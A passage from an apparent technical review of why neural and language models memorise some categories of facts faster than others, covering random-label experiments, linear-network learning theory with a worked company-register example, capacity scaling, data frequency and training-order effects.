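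Zhong and colleagues also replaced the parameters of BERT, the language model they were testing, with random numbers, so any correct answer had to come from the tuning facts. One prompt-tuning method still got some answers right, mostly by making the model give the most common value. Lu and colleagues' two runs with the largest model serve as a similar control. Since the randomly initialised model reached 30.43%, pretraining can account for only about two percentage points of the pretrained model's held-out accuracy. The rest must come from the training facts, but this comparison can't separate the effect of skew from that of cues.

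Facts that were predictable in this way were also easier for the original BERT. Zhong and colleagues classed 10,546 of the 34,039 test facts as easy because at least one of three models fitted to the tuning facts got them right. With handwritten prompts, which involved no tuning, BERT answered 41.5% of the easy facts and 24.3% of the others correctly. It may have stored the easy facts better or guessed them correctly more often, and Zhong and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their controls.

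Skew also inflates estimates of how much ordinary text a model has memorised. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) compares the probability of a continuation after its own opening with its average probability after 5,000 random openings. In the largest models tested, with 13 billion parameters, 55–90% of the sequences that an earlier criterion would class as memorised were common continuations. The method needs no retraining, and in a small trial with 50 sequences its scores correlated with counterfactual memorisation at 0.71.

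This comparison works much like a shuffled-key baseline, so it can mislead when names contain cues. A model that has never seen a particular Zhangjiajie company may still give 110.49 a high probability after its name and a low one after random company names. The comparison would then suggest memorisation when the model had only made a good guess from the name.

### A test that could separate the two

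A direct test would measure rote storage only on facts that the model could not have guessed. For one attribute at a time, researchers could train several dozen models, each too small to memorise everything, on random halves of the companies. They could check whether each fact was guessable by testing the models that had not seen that company. They would then set aside the guessable facts and measure r, the share of the other facts that models trained on those companies got right. If r showed no relation to held-out accuracy across the attributes, the relation in Lu and colleagues' chart could come from guessing alone. If r rose with held-out accuracy, models would also be better at storing the unguessable facts of predictable attributes.

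Calculating r from the two published bars for each attribute would be quicker but less reliable. For a category with a memorisation rate of 0.92 and a true g of 0.9, r is 0.2, but it falls to 0.11 if g is overestimated by one percentage point and rises to 0.27 if g is underestimated by the same amount. Because overestimating g lowers r, errors in g create a spurious negative relation between the two unless the researchers use separate groups of held-out companies for each side of the comparison.

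Shuffling the keys would then show whether the cues were responsible. If r for longitude were higher with the real names than with shuffled ones, the cues would have helped the model store longitudes it could not guess. They might help only by leaving fewer facts to store, since a model that can guess half the longitudes has more capacity for the other half. To check this, the researchers could shrink the shuffled dataset until it had as many unguessable facts as the real one. The real names would lose their advantage if the cues had only freed capacity, but keep it if the cues had also made individual values easier to store, for example by supplying the first few digits of a longitude.

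## Why does input-output correlation help with both?

Correlation speeds up memorisation because training strengthens an association faster when more facts support it. It produces generalisation when the keys of those facts share a feature, because new keys can have that feature too. Mathematical analysis of simple networks makes this precise and shows that a network can memorise faster without being able to generalise. A surprising result about image classifiers brought the question to prominence in 2016.

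### Networks can learn random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of training images with random ones. One of their networks, with about 1.6 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on random training labels for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy on new images was 9.78%, no better than chance, while the same network trained on the true labels scored 85.75%. A network trained on a million ImageNet pictures with 1,000 possible labels also learned 95.2% of its random labels.

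With random labels, the memorisation rate stayed at 100% while held-out accuracy fell to the level of guessing. This was a problem for classical learning theory, which attributed good performance on new data to limits on what a model could fit. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that a network limited to simple rules should have failed to fit the random labels. Since the same network can generalise well or not at all, the explanation for generalisation has to involve the data.

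Random labels took longer to learn, though Zhang and colleagues describe the difference as only a small constant factor. Their networks started to fit random labels sooner when the images were random too. The researchers suggest that random images are easier to tell apart than photographs of the same kind of object. If so, similarity between inputs would make arbitrary labels harder to learn, although it helps when similar inputs share a label.

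In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images and tested the networks on new, correctly labelled images. Accuracy on the new images peaked before the networks had fitted the training set, then fell as they fitted the random labels. The networks had evidently learned the patterns shared by correctly labelled images before they memorised the random labels.

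Arpit and colleagues also trained a network for a single epoch from 100 different starting points. With real data, it classified many images correctly almost every time and others almost never. These differences in difficulty were far smaller with random data. When they replaced images with noise, the time needed to fit the training set rose more steeply with the number of examples than it did for real images, because what the network learns from some real images helps it fit others, while it has to memorise each noise image separately.

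### How a linear network learns

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analysed a network simple enough to solve exactly. It has input units, a hidden layer and output units, and it is linear, so each unit after the input layer computes only a weighted sum. If x is the list of input values for an item, the network's output is

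ŷ = W₂W₁x

where the matrix W₁ holds the weights from the inputs to the hidden layer, and W₂ holds those from the hidden layer to the outputs. After each example, training changes the weights slightly to reduce the squared error ‖y − ŷ‖², where y is the correct output.

If the changes are small enough, the weights follow the average effect of all the examples in an epoch. This average depends on the training data only through two matrices:

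C = average of yxᵀ

K = average of xxᵀ

C is the correlation matrix. Its entry in row m and column j is the average product of output m and input j, so it is large when the two are often active together. K contains the same averages for pairs of inputs. The weights then change according to

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁K)

τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁K)W₁ᵀ

Here t is time in epochs and τ = 1/(Pλ), where P is the number of training examples and λ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change. The term in brackets is the part of the correlation the network has not yet learned. The change in each layer's weights also depends on the other layer's weights, so an association grows slowly while both layers' weights are small.

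A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits C into separate associations, or modes:

C = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each mode, v is a pattern of inputs, u is a pattern of outputs, and the singular value s measures how strongly the data link the two. In an example from Saxe and colleagues, the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. A strong mode separates animals from plants. Its v is positive for the canary and salmon and negative for the oak and rose, and its u is positive for being able to move and negative for having roots. Weaker modes separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

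Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong, so that K is the identity matrix, and that all the weights start small. Each mode then develops almost independently of the others. Let a be the strength that a mode has reached in the network. The two layers contribute equally to it, √a each, and the equations reduce to

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow at the start, when a is small, and again at the end, when a is close to s. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

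a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is the initial strength. If a mode starts at a small strength ε, it comes within ε of its final strength after about

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

epochs. The logarithm changes slowly, so the learning time is roughly inversely proportional to s, and an association twice as strong takes about half as long to learn.

This result depends on the hidden layer. With a single layer of weights, the corresponding equation is τ db/dt = s − b, where b is the strength of the mode, and the learning time is τ ln(s/ε). All modes then develop at nearly the same speed, however strong they are.

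Learning strong modes before weak ones also causes temporary mistakes. When the network has learned to separate animals from plants, but not yet the bird from the fish, it partly predicts that the salmon can fly. The prediction fades once the weaker mode develops.

### A worked example with companies

In this example, each of P companies has its own input unit, which is 1 for that company and 0 for all others. Each possible value has its own output unit. No two input units are ever active together, so K has 1/P on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

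Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, give the more general solution that this case needs. Let d be the eigenvalue of K for the mode's input pattern, which measures how strongly that pattern occurs in the inputs. The mode then grows to a final strength of s/d instead of s, which gives a learning time of about

t = (τ/s) ln(s/(dε))

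A value that belongs to one company, such as a registration number, has a single non-zero entry of 1/P in its row of C, so its mode has a singular value of 1/P. If 100 companies share a value, its row has 100 entries of 1/P, and the singular value is the row's Euclidean length, √100/P = 10/P. Ignoring the logarithm, the network learns the shared value ten times sooner. With ε = 0.001, the logarithm reduces this to about 7.5 times, because the stronger mode has further to grow.

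This does not help with a new company. Its input unit was never active during training, so the weights from that unit are still close to their small initialisation. The output is therefore almost zero for every value, including the one that 100 other companies share.

We now add an input unit for the region. It is active for all 100 companies, and could represent a place name that appears in all their names. The row of C gains an entry of 100/P, because the region unit and the value are active together 100 times. The singular value becomes √(100 + 100²)/P, or about 100.5/P, and d becomes 101/P.

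After training, the weight from the region unit to the value is 100/101, and the weight from each company's own unit is 1/101. A company from the training set activates both units, so the output is 1. For a new company in the same region, only the region unit has a trained weight, so the output is 100/101, about 99% of the full output.

The table gives the learning times for ε = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.001. The number of companies cancels out because τ contains 1/P.

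| Who has the value | s | d | Epochs with a hidden layer | Epochs with one layer of weights | Output for a new company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 1/P | 1/P | 6,900 | 6,900 | about 0 |
| 100 companies, no region unit | 10/P | 1/P | 920 | 9,200 | about 0 |
| 100 companies, with a region unit | 100.5/P | 101/P | 69 | 68 | 0.99 |

Shared values speed up memorisation if the network has a hidden layer. Shared input features speed it up with or without a hidden layer, and they also enable generalisation. A network could therefore memorise a category of facts quickly but be unable to guess the values reliably for new companies, if many companies shared the same values and their names didn't indicate which value each one had.

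The region unit barely helps the network learn registration numbers. The network can only link it equally to all 100 numbers in the region, which gives a new company an output of about 0.01 for each. To tell the companies apart, the network needs 99 more modes, and each has the same singular value, 1/P, as without the region unit.

The only way a cue can help the linear network store values it cannot guess is by saving space. A hidden layer with 100 units can hold at most 100 modes, which is enough to reproduce 100 unique values exactly. If the companies come in regional groups of 100, and every company in a group has the same value, the same layer can reproduce the values of 10,000 companies. Real networks store far more than one fact per hidden unit, so this ratio does not apply to them, but a cue probably still saves space.

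Limited space also links learning speed to the final memorisation rate. The strongest modes develop first and take up the hidden layer, so a network that is too small never learns the weakest. Lu and colleagues' overloaded model, with 44 million parameters, was similarly short of space. Under the theory, attributes with strong shared patterns should have high memorisation rates and identifiers low ones, and their chart appears to show this order. The theory would also explain why the model attributed one fruit shop's capital to another, if the model had learned the association between capital and trade but had no room for differences between shops.

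### Coherent groups and new items

Saxe and colleagues also use singular values to explain why some groups of things are easier to learn than others. Dogs have many properties in common, whereas blue things share little except their colour. To measure this, they consider a group of K_o items with K_f characteristic properties, in a collection of N_o items and N_f properties. Each characteristic property occurs with probability p in the group, and the background probability is q. The coherence of the group is

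[(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

If the coherence is 1 or less, the network does not learn the group at all. Above 1, it learns the group more accurately as the coherence rises.

Suppose that the factor in square brackets is 1 and the collection has 1,000 items and 1,600 properties. A group of 40 items with 40 shared properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it. A group of 30 items with 30 shared properties has a coherence of 0.71, so the network doesn't detect it. If the collection grows to 4,000 items and the smaller group grows in proportion, to 120 items, the group's coherence doubles to 1.42.

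This kind of growth may be one reason Lu and colleagues' models guessed better with more training facts. As the register grows, a model can learn patterns that were previously too faint, even if each still covers the same share of companies.

In this analysis every item has its own input unit, so the network can infer nothing about a new item until it learns at least one fact about it. Saxe and colleagues give the example of an invented creature, a "blick", that can move. The network stores this by adjusting only the weights from the blick's input unit to the hidden layer. Its output for another property n is then

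ŷₙ = hₙ · hₘ / ‖hₘ‖²

where m is the known property, and hₘ and hₙ are the lists of numbers that represent the two properties in the hidden layer. If the two always occur together in the training data, the lists are identical and the output is 1. If they have no modes in common, the output is 0.

Similarly, a network trained on a company register could infer which authority registered a new company after learning the company's district code. Lu and colleagues' models were given only the names of new companies, but a place mentioned in a company's name can support the same inference.

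The same theory describes how the network extends a new property to familiar items. A network taught early in training that a pine has some property attributes it to many other items. Later in training, it attributes a new property only to the pine's close relatives, because by then the hidden layer represents different kinds of item more distinctly.

### When values are only partly predictable

In practice, a value usually depends partly on the cue and partly on the individual company. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018) extended the linear theory to this situation in *An Analytic Theory of Generalization Dynamics and Transfer Learning*. They added random noise to the outputs of one linear network, the teacher, and trained another network, the student, on the noisy outputs. The teacher's modes are the true patterns, and the test measures how well the student reproduces the teacher's noise-free outputs.

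Noise alone creates modes in the training data, because random numbers always contain some accidental associations. If A is the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs, between 0 and 1, and the noise has unit strength, these accidental modes have singular values of up to 1 + √A. In very large networks, a true pattern of strength s̄ can be recovered only if

s̄ > A^(1/4)

With 100 inputs and 50 outputs, for example, the threshold is 0.84. Below it, the strongest modes in the training data have no overlap with the true pattern. A large enough student can still memorise every training output, because it can learn the noise too, but it does not generalise at all.

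Above the threshold, recovery improves gradually as the pattern gets stronger. Lampinen and Ganguli derive the lowest test error gradient descent can reach when the teacher has a single pattern. The error is scaled so that a network that always outputs zero scores 1. With equal numbers of inputs and outputs, their formula gives 0.92 for a pattern of strength 1 and 0.16 for one of strength 3. The student reaches this minimum partway through training. After that it learns more of the noise and its test error rises, much as in Arpit and colleagues' experiments with partly random labels.

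The theory also explains why networks learn shuffled data later. Lampinen and Ganguli replaced the teacher's outputs with random numbers that had the same overall variance, but this variance was spread thinly over all the modes instead of concentrated in a few strong ones.

In the example with 100 inputs and 50 outputs, a single pattern of strength 10 produces a mode of strength about 10.1 in the training data. After randomisation, no mode is stronger than about 3. The time to learn a mode of strength s is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the first large drop in training error takes about three times as long to appear. Zhang and colleagues observed a similarly moderate delay for images, although real classifiers differ from this model in many ways.

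Learning several attributes together can help a network learn a weak pattern. When Lampinen and Ganguli trained a student network on two tasks at once, it could learn a task that was too noisy to learn alone if the other task depended on similar input features and had a stronger pattern. The outputs of the two tasks did not have to be similar. Tasks that depended on different features could interfere with each other. In a company register, place names help to predict longitude, latitude, district code and registration authority, so learning each of these attributes might make the others easier to guess.

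### The same link in a kernel

Another line of theory describes learning through a kernel, a table that gives a similarity for every pair of training inputs. When training corrects the output for one input, it also changes the outputs for similar inputs. These changes speed up learning if similar inputs should have the same output. Otherwise, training has to undo them.

For the regional group of 100 companies, similarity can be defined as the number of active input units two companies share. A company shares 2 with itself, 1 with any other company in the group, and 0 with a company in a different region. The kernel has an eigenvalue of 101 for the pattern in which all 100 companies have the same value, and an eigenvalue of 1 for every pattern of differences between them. With a fixed kernel, the error along each pattern shrinks at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, so the network learns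 a region-wide value 101 times as fast as the differences. The table above shows the same ratio for the network with one layer of weights.

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, used a kernel to analyse nonlinear networks whose hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output a weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The kernel's properties explain why these networks train more slowly on random labels. They also give an upper bound on test error that depends on the training data but not on the size of the network. On handwritten digits and CIFAR photographs, the measure used in the bound clearly separated true labels from random ones.

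The same mathematical object therefore connects fast training with good generalisation in nonlinear networks as well as linear ones. But an upper bound only guarantees that the error will not exceed some level, so two categories of fact could have different bounds and still be equally easy to guess.

### Networks learn the average answer first

The strongest mode is often one that does not depend on the input. Rubruck and colleagues studied linear networks with bias terms, which act like an extra input unit that is active for every example. They proved that when the data have a certain symmetry, the mode linking this constant input to the average output has the largest singular value. The network therefore starts by giving the average output for every input, and only later distinguishes between inputs.

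When a category's values are skewed, its memorisation rate and held-out accuracy are both higher early in training. Suppose that 90% of the companies in the register are open and the network has a bias unit. The mode for the average status has a singular value of about 0.9, whatever the number of companies. With 10,000 companies, the regional mode from the worked example has a singular value of about 0.01. So the network learns to output 0.9 for "open" and 0.1 for "closed" for every company long before it learns anything about regions.

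Rubruck and colleagues found the same early phase in convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier. The phase appeared even without bias terms when the inputs were ordinary images of digits, because such images have much in common, and what they share acts like a constant input. The phase disappeared when the researchers moved each class of digit to its own part of a larger image, so that the classes no longer overlapped. Company names also overlap, since many contain the same few words, and a network could learn the average answer from those words alone.

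The researchers also spent three days teaching people which pictures of plants went with which planets. Early on, the participants chose the most widely shared plants too often, even for planets that did not have them. The networks behaved similarly, but the experiment could not show whether the cause was the same.

### How far the theory carries over

The exact solutions require a linear network, squared error, a low learning rate and small initial weights that are similar in size across the two layers. The input patterns in C must also be eigenvectors of K, which holds in the worked example but at best roughly for real names. Saxe and colleagues note that a network with substantial knowledge at the start may learn quite differently. The solutions therefore do not cover runs that start from pretrained parameters, such as one of the two runs of Lu and colleagues' largest model.

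Separate input units also keep facts from interfering with each other. In the worked example, learning a unique value takes the same number of epochs with a thousand companies as with a million, if the hidden layer is large enough. By contrast, Arpit and colleagues' image networks needed more epochs as the training set grew. A linear network cannot learn a task in which only a combination of inputs predicts the output.

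Simulations suggest that some of the main results also hold in non-linear networks. Lampinen and Ganguli trained networks with non-linear hidden units on the same noisy data and again saw learning in stages, followed by overfitting. The non-linear networks began to overfit earlier, particularly the deeper ones. This is probably because, once such a network has learned a strong pattern, it can use the same hidden units to fit the noise, so it can memorise arbitrary details before weak modes develop.

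*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) extended the exact theory to certain ReLU networks. For any one input, some hidden units are on and the rest are off, and those that are on behave like a linear network. The paper grouped hidden units that are active for the same inputs into pathways. Each pathway has its own correlation matrix, calculated from the examples that activate it, and the singular values of that matrix control how fast the pathway learns. In a small test problem, a network with 128 hidden units closely followed whichever of two possible sets of pathways learned faster.

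Another of their tasks resembles learning fact triples. The input named an object and a context, much like a key and an attribute, and the network had to give the object's properties in that context. The network developed pathways that served several contexts, rather than a separate pathway for each, because this reduced the error fastest. The reuse became stronger with more contexts and more hidden layers. If language models behave similarly, attributes that depend on the same cue could share much of their storage.

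The method only partly explains how networks memorise facts, because it takes as given which units are on for which inputs. For a large model, that is a large part of what needs explaining. Jarvis and colleagues also gave each object its own input unit, so the experiment does not test guesses about unfamiliar keys.

For transformers the evidence is less direct. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* applies the same reasoning to language models. A solution that works for many examples receives more frequent and more consistent updates than one that works for a single example, so it tends to develop first. The argument is plausible because it does not depend on linearity, but it rests on analogy and gives no formula for how much sooner a transformer will learn a given attribute.

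In the 2026 study of small language models trained on an artificial grammar, the larger models learned the grammar before they favoured the strings they had seen, which agrees with the predicted order. Mehri and Schütze's results point to a complication, because a pretrained model can also generalise through what it already knows about a key. A correlation matrix calculated from the names alone would miss such connections, but one calculated from the model's internal activity might include them.

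## What else makes facts easy to memorise?

Facts are also easier to memorise when they appear more often in training, when the model is larger, and when less other material takes up its capacity. Most of these conditions add no information about how keys relate to values, so a category can be easy to memorise even when the values of unseen keys are impossible to guess.

The same distinction applies to ordinary text. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) sorts the passages that language models memorise into those that occur many times in the training data, those that follow a simple template (such as counting upwards), and the rest. Learning to count lets a model continue sequences it has never seen, but seeing one prayer thousands of times doesn't let it recite a different one.

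### Repetition

Lu and colleagues define a model's capacity as the largest number of facts on which it still reaches a memorisation rate of 95%. They measured it after different numbers of epochs and fitted the curve

C = C* − α_E · exp(−β_E · E)

where C is the capacity after E epochs, C* is the limit that it approaches, and α_E and β_E are constants. Most of the rise came between about 35 and 1,000 epochs. To check the limit, they gave a model 10% more facts than C*. It still could not memorise them accurately after 3,000 epochs.

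The figure of 35 epochs depends partly on the training settings. Each update to the parameters used 512 facts, so one epoch of 100,000 facts is about 195 updates. Smaller batches would give more updates per epoch and might lower the figure. A model can also memorise many facts before it reaches 95%.

The first few epochs also improve guesses about unseen companies, since a network needs time to learn that "Zhangjiajie" goes with a longitude near 110. After that, repetition mainly helps it store individual values. With a budget of ten million training examples, a researcher could show a model 100,000 facts a hundred times each or ten million facts once each. The first choice would probably give a higher memorisation rate, and the second would probably give better guesses, because the model would see more places and trades.

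### Model size

Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters outside the embedding table. Lu and colleagues fitted a straight line to the capacities of models with up to about 38 million such parameters, and the line correctly predicted the capacity of a model with 308 million. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same relationship with invented facts, and their estimate of 2 bits per parameter held even when they stored each parameter in 8 bits.

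The number of Wikidata facts memorised also grew linearly with model size. Lu and colleagues extrapolate that memorising all 15 billion Wikidata facts in 100 epochs would take a trillion parameters, or about 67 per fact. This estimate is very uncertain because a model with a trillion parameters would be over 3,000 times the size of their largest.

Size also matters in much larger models. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 language models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and checked the answers against bibliographic databases. In three of the four model families they compared, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the accuracy score by 0.22 to 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 1. A tenfold increase in the number of published works on the topic raised it by about 0.08. These scores mostly reflect memorisation, because a model can guess a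 plausible year or journal but not the title and identifier of a real article.

It is less clear whether size helps with guessing. A larger network has room to learn weaker patterns, but it can also memorise examples without learning the pattern behind them. In *Too Big to Think*, a network with 1,460 parameters learned single-digit arithmetic and correctly answered four sums that the researchers had withheld from training, such as 5 + 7, while three larger networks answered none of them correctly.

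This is weak evidence against large models. The scores are the best from many checks during training, and those checks included the withheld sums. The smallest network also failed on every addition when the researchers extended the range of numbers to 19, so it had not learned addition in general.

### Frequency

Lu and colleagues tested the effect of frequency by training a model with 30 million parameters on two unrelated categories of 100,000 facts each, such as companies' longitudes and books' authors. When they repeated the facts of one category more often within each epoch, that category's memorisation rate rose and the other's fell. The facts of the rarer category still appeared as often per epoch as before, so its rate probably fell because the two categories competed for the model's capacity.

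In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that this competition can prevent a model from memorising facts almost entirely. They mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters memorised almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up a quarter or less of the training data, but accuracy rose steadily as their share increased beyond 30%. At a share of 20%, accuracy stayed near zero even after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. The 1,000 epochs that were enough in Lu and colleagues' experiments may therefore not be enough when a model also has to learn language.

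Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by how much each bit of capacity reduces the loss. For facts alone, the lowest possible loss is

L(M) = L₀ + p · max(H − M, 0)

where M is the model's capacity in bits, H is the total entropy of the facts, p is how often each fact appears, and L₀ is the loss that remains when the model knows every fact. Each bit spent on facts reduces the loss by p until the model has stored them all.

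If facts make up a share r of the training data, each bit of model capacity used for them reduces the overall loss by rp. A bit used for web text reduces the loss by less as the model grows, because the model learns the most useful regularities first. If the loss on web text falls as M^(−α), the reduction per bit is proportional to (1 − r)M^(−α−1). A small model therefore gains more from web text and does not learn the facts. Once a model is large enough, its next bit reduces the loss more if used for facts, so the minimum frequency at which it learns a fact is roughly proportional to 1/M^(α+1).

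Models trained on biographies of varying frequency had a measured exponent of 1.15, close to the predicted 1.28. At that rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

The theory also implies that a model may memorise more if researchers discard some facts. In a model with 410 million parameters, accuracy rose from near zero to 24% when the researchers kept a quarter of the biographies, and to 40% when they kept 56%. It fell back to near zero at 62.5%, because each biography then appeared too rarely. *Cram Less to Fit More* also proposes pruning the training data. It reports that models memorise less than their capacity allows when the facts contain more information than the models can hold, particularly when some facts appear much more often than others.

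None of this helps with unseen people, because Gu and colleagues chose every birth date, employer and university at random. Frequency can therefore raise memorisation by tens of percentage points while accuracy on unseen people stays at chance. For real facts, pruning might make guesses worse, since Lu and colleagues' models guessed better when they had seen more distinct facts. Common values, unlike repeated facts, can help with unseen cases. A model that has learned that most companies are open can use this to guess a new company's status, but seeing one company's status repeatedly doesn't help it guess another's.

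In some recent models, frequency seems to matter less for well-known facts. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts that contradicted facts the models had learned, such as a country's capital. Models generally gave the memorised answer more often for frequent names, but this effect disappeared in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Perhaps even the less frequent names were common enough for these models to learn the facts well. The experiment measured which of two answers a model preferred, so it is only indirect evidence about how models store facts.

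### Competition between easy and hard categories

Lu and colleagues also tested how training on an easier and a harder category together affects the memorisation of each. They trained separate models with 30 million parameters on 100,000 facts from each category, then trained one model with twice as many parameters outside the embedding table on both categories. The easier category was longitude, and the harder one was either credit numbers or representatives' names. Compared with the separate models, the joint model memorised more of the harder category and less of the easier one.

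They conclude that language models pay more attention to facts that are harder to memorise. But the same result could occur without any preference for hard facts. Suppose that an easy fact takes 8 bits to store and a hard one 12, and that each small model can hold 600,000 bits. Trained separately, the small models memorise 75% of the easy category and 50% of the hard one. A joint model with 1.2 million bits could divide its capacity in several ways:

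| Use of capacity in the joint model | Easy category | Hard category |
|---|---|---|
| Half the bits for each category | 75% | 50% |
| Every fact equally likely to be stored | 60% | 60% |
| As many facts as possible | 100% | 33% |

If every fact has the same chance of being memorised, the memorisation rate rises for the harder category and falls for the easier one, as Lu and colleagues observed. Hard facts then take up more than half the capacity only because each one is larger. A clear preference for hard facts would push their memorisation rate above that of the easy facts, but Lu and colleagues describe only the rise and the fall.

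In Gu and colleagues' theory, all three divisions give the same loss, because each stored bit reduces the loss equally when the facts are equally frequent. The outcome would then depend on how training proceeds. With cross-entropy loss, the push towards the right value is proportional to 1 − p(v | k, a), so a fact the model already predicts with 95% probability produces a tenth of the push of a fact at 50%. Hard facts stay wrong for longer and so influence the parameters more, which may fully account for the extra "attention".

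Longer training could also explain part of the result. If both experiments used the same number of epochs, the joint model had twice as many updates, because each epoch contained twice as many facts. That could have helped the harder category if the small models had not finished learning it, but it would not explain why the easier category did worse.

Lu and colleagues did not test the joint model on unseen companies. Storing more credit numbers would not have helped it guess those companies' numbers. But it might well still have guessed their longitudes, despite the competition for capacity, because a rule that links place names to longitudes takes little space compared with thousands of individual coordinates.

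Training on two attributes together can also make them easier to memorise if they are related. A model with 20 million parameters memorised company types and type codes better together than separately, as it did representatives' titles and title codes. The correlation between the two values for each company saved space. Unrelated attributes lowered each other's memorisation rate, and adding reversed or derived versions of the same facts did not save space in this way.

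Competition can also reduce generalisation. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on facts together with a task such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, it memorised fewer facts and did slightly worse on new examples of the task.

### Order of training

The order of training had a far larger effect. Lu and colleagues took a 30-million-parameter model that had learned 200,000 facts from one category and trained it on 200,000 facts from another, without repeating the first set.

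| First category | Second category | First: before → after | Second: alone → when learned second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longitudes | Authors | 20.9% → 0% | 76.1% → 13.1% |
| Authors | Longitudes | 76.1% → 0% | 20.9% → 17.7% |
| Credit numbers | Representatives' names | 30.7% → 0% | 38.9% → 32.6% |
| Representatives' names | Credit numbers | 38.9% → 0.1% | 30.7% → 20.6% |

The model lost almost everything it had learned first. Lu and colleagues suggest this may be why language models remember rare facts poorly, since later training could overwrite a fact that appears only early. But their experiment is an extreme case, because ordinary pretraining mixes many kinds of text throughout.

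A score of zero also does not prove that the model had lost the information. After long training on longitudes alone, it might answer every prompt with a number, even prompts about authors. Researchers could check whether its wrong answers are numbers, or whether it relearns the facts about authors faster than a new model learns them, but Lu and colleagues report neither check.

The second category also suffered, which overwriting does not explain. The model memorised only 13.1% of the authors after learning longitudes, compared with 76.1% when it learned authors alone. Parameters adapted to longitudes may be a poor starting point for learning authors. The learning rate may also have contributed. For models of this size, the best rate for Wikidata, the source of the authors, was twice the best rate for the company register. Lu and colleagues do not say which rate they used in the second stage.

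The most recently learned category has the highest memorisation rate, but its recency doesn't indicate how predictable its values are. Researchers could check whether the model also loses its ability to guess by testing it on unseen longitudes before and after it learns the facts about authors. If the model still linked place names to longitudes after forgetting the individual values, it would have kept its ability to guess despite losing the facts it learned from.

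The table also shows that longitudes were the easier category with 100,000 facts, but with 200,000 they had a lower rate than credit numbers and names.

The number of facts alone probably doesn't explain the reversal. If a model can store a fixed number of facts from a category, halving the dataset would double the rates to about 42% for longitudes and 61% for credit numbers and leave their order unchanged. Guessing makes the reversal harder to explain, because a model can guess the same share of longitudes in a dataset of any size and so should do relatively better on them when there are too many facts to store.

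Longitudes average 15.1 tokens, credit numbers 13.5 and representatives' names 2.7, so length may explain why longitudes did worse than names, but it is unlikely to explain why they did worse than credit numbers. Training time could also affect the ranking of categories by difficulty if the categories improve at different speeds, but Lu and colleagues do not state the number of epochs for either experiment. Recording the memorisation rates after every epoch, with both 100,000 and 200,000 facts, would show whether the ranking changes with training time.

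### Varied wording

Varied wording can make a fact slower to memorise but easier to recall in a new context. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) studied this with ten templates and 100 invented facts, each an arbitrary pair of tokens. Each template placed a fact's two tokens in a sequence of 50 and filled the other positions according to its own statistical rules. The researchers varied the share of templates in which each fact appeared from 10% to 90%, and kept the overall frequency of facts and templates roughly the same.

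Small four-layer transformers were trained for 30,000 steps, then given the first half of a sequence and tested on whether they produced the right second token. With familiar combinations of fact and template, the models eventually reached perfect recall at every level of variety, though they generally took longer when each fact appeared in more templates.

The results were different when a familiar fact appeared in a template the model had not seen it in. If the position of the facts varied between templates, models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates often failed, and more training did not help. If the position was fixed, low variety caused only a slight delay. After about 3,000 steps, models trained with intermediate variety recalled facts best in new templates. By 16,000 steps, models trained with high variety had caught up.

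Low variety seems to have prevented the models from learning a general solution, although they had enough capacity for one. The researchers copied the two layers that convert tokens into numbers and back from a model trained with high variety, and kept them fixed while training the rest of another model on facts that each appeared in one template. Recall in new templates improved considerably. Copying only one of the two layers was not enough.

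This experiment measures transfer to new wording. It can't show generalisation to unseen keys, because the pairs are arbitrary and a new first token gives no information about its second token. Similarly, training on different phrasings of one real company's longitude would not help a model predict another company's location.

Wording also affects how often large pretrained models rely on memorised answers. Fouilhé and colleagues found that changing only the phrasing of a question could shift this rate by up to 80 percentage points.

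### Rote learning before meaning

Models do not always need varied wording during the first stage of learning. Wu and colleagues had models memorise invented facts in which a meaningless token replaced the relation, using the same token for all facts of one relation. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions. The table shows the results for 100 facts about authors, after one epoch of fine-tuning on 50 of them with a single question wording.

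| Epochs of rote training | Accuracy with the meaningless token | Accuracy with the trained question | Accuracy with new wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 38% | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 94% | 89% |
| 10 | 100% | 94% | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 98% |

More rote training made the facts easier to retrieve through ordinary questions. Accuracy on new wordings rose even between the sixth and tenth epochs, after accuracy with the meaningless token had reached 100%. Scoring was more lenient than in Lu and colleagues' experiments, because an answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the next 50 tokens.

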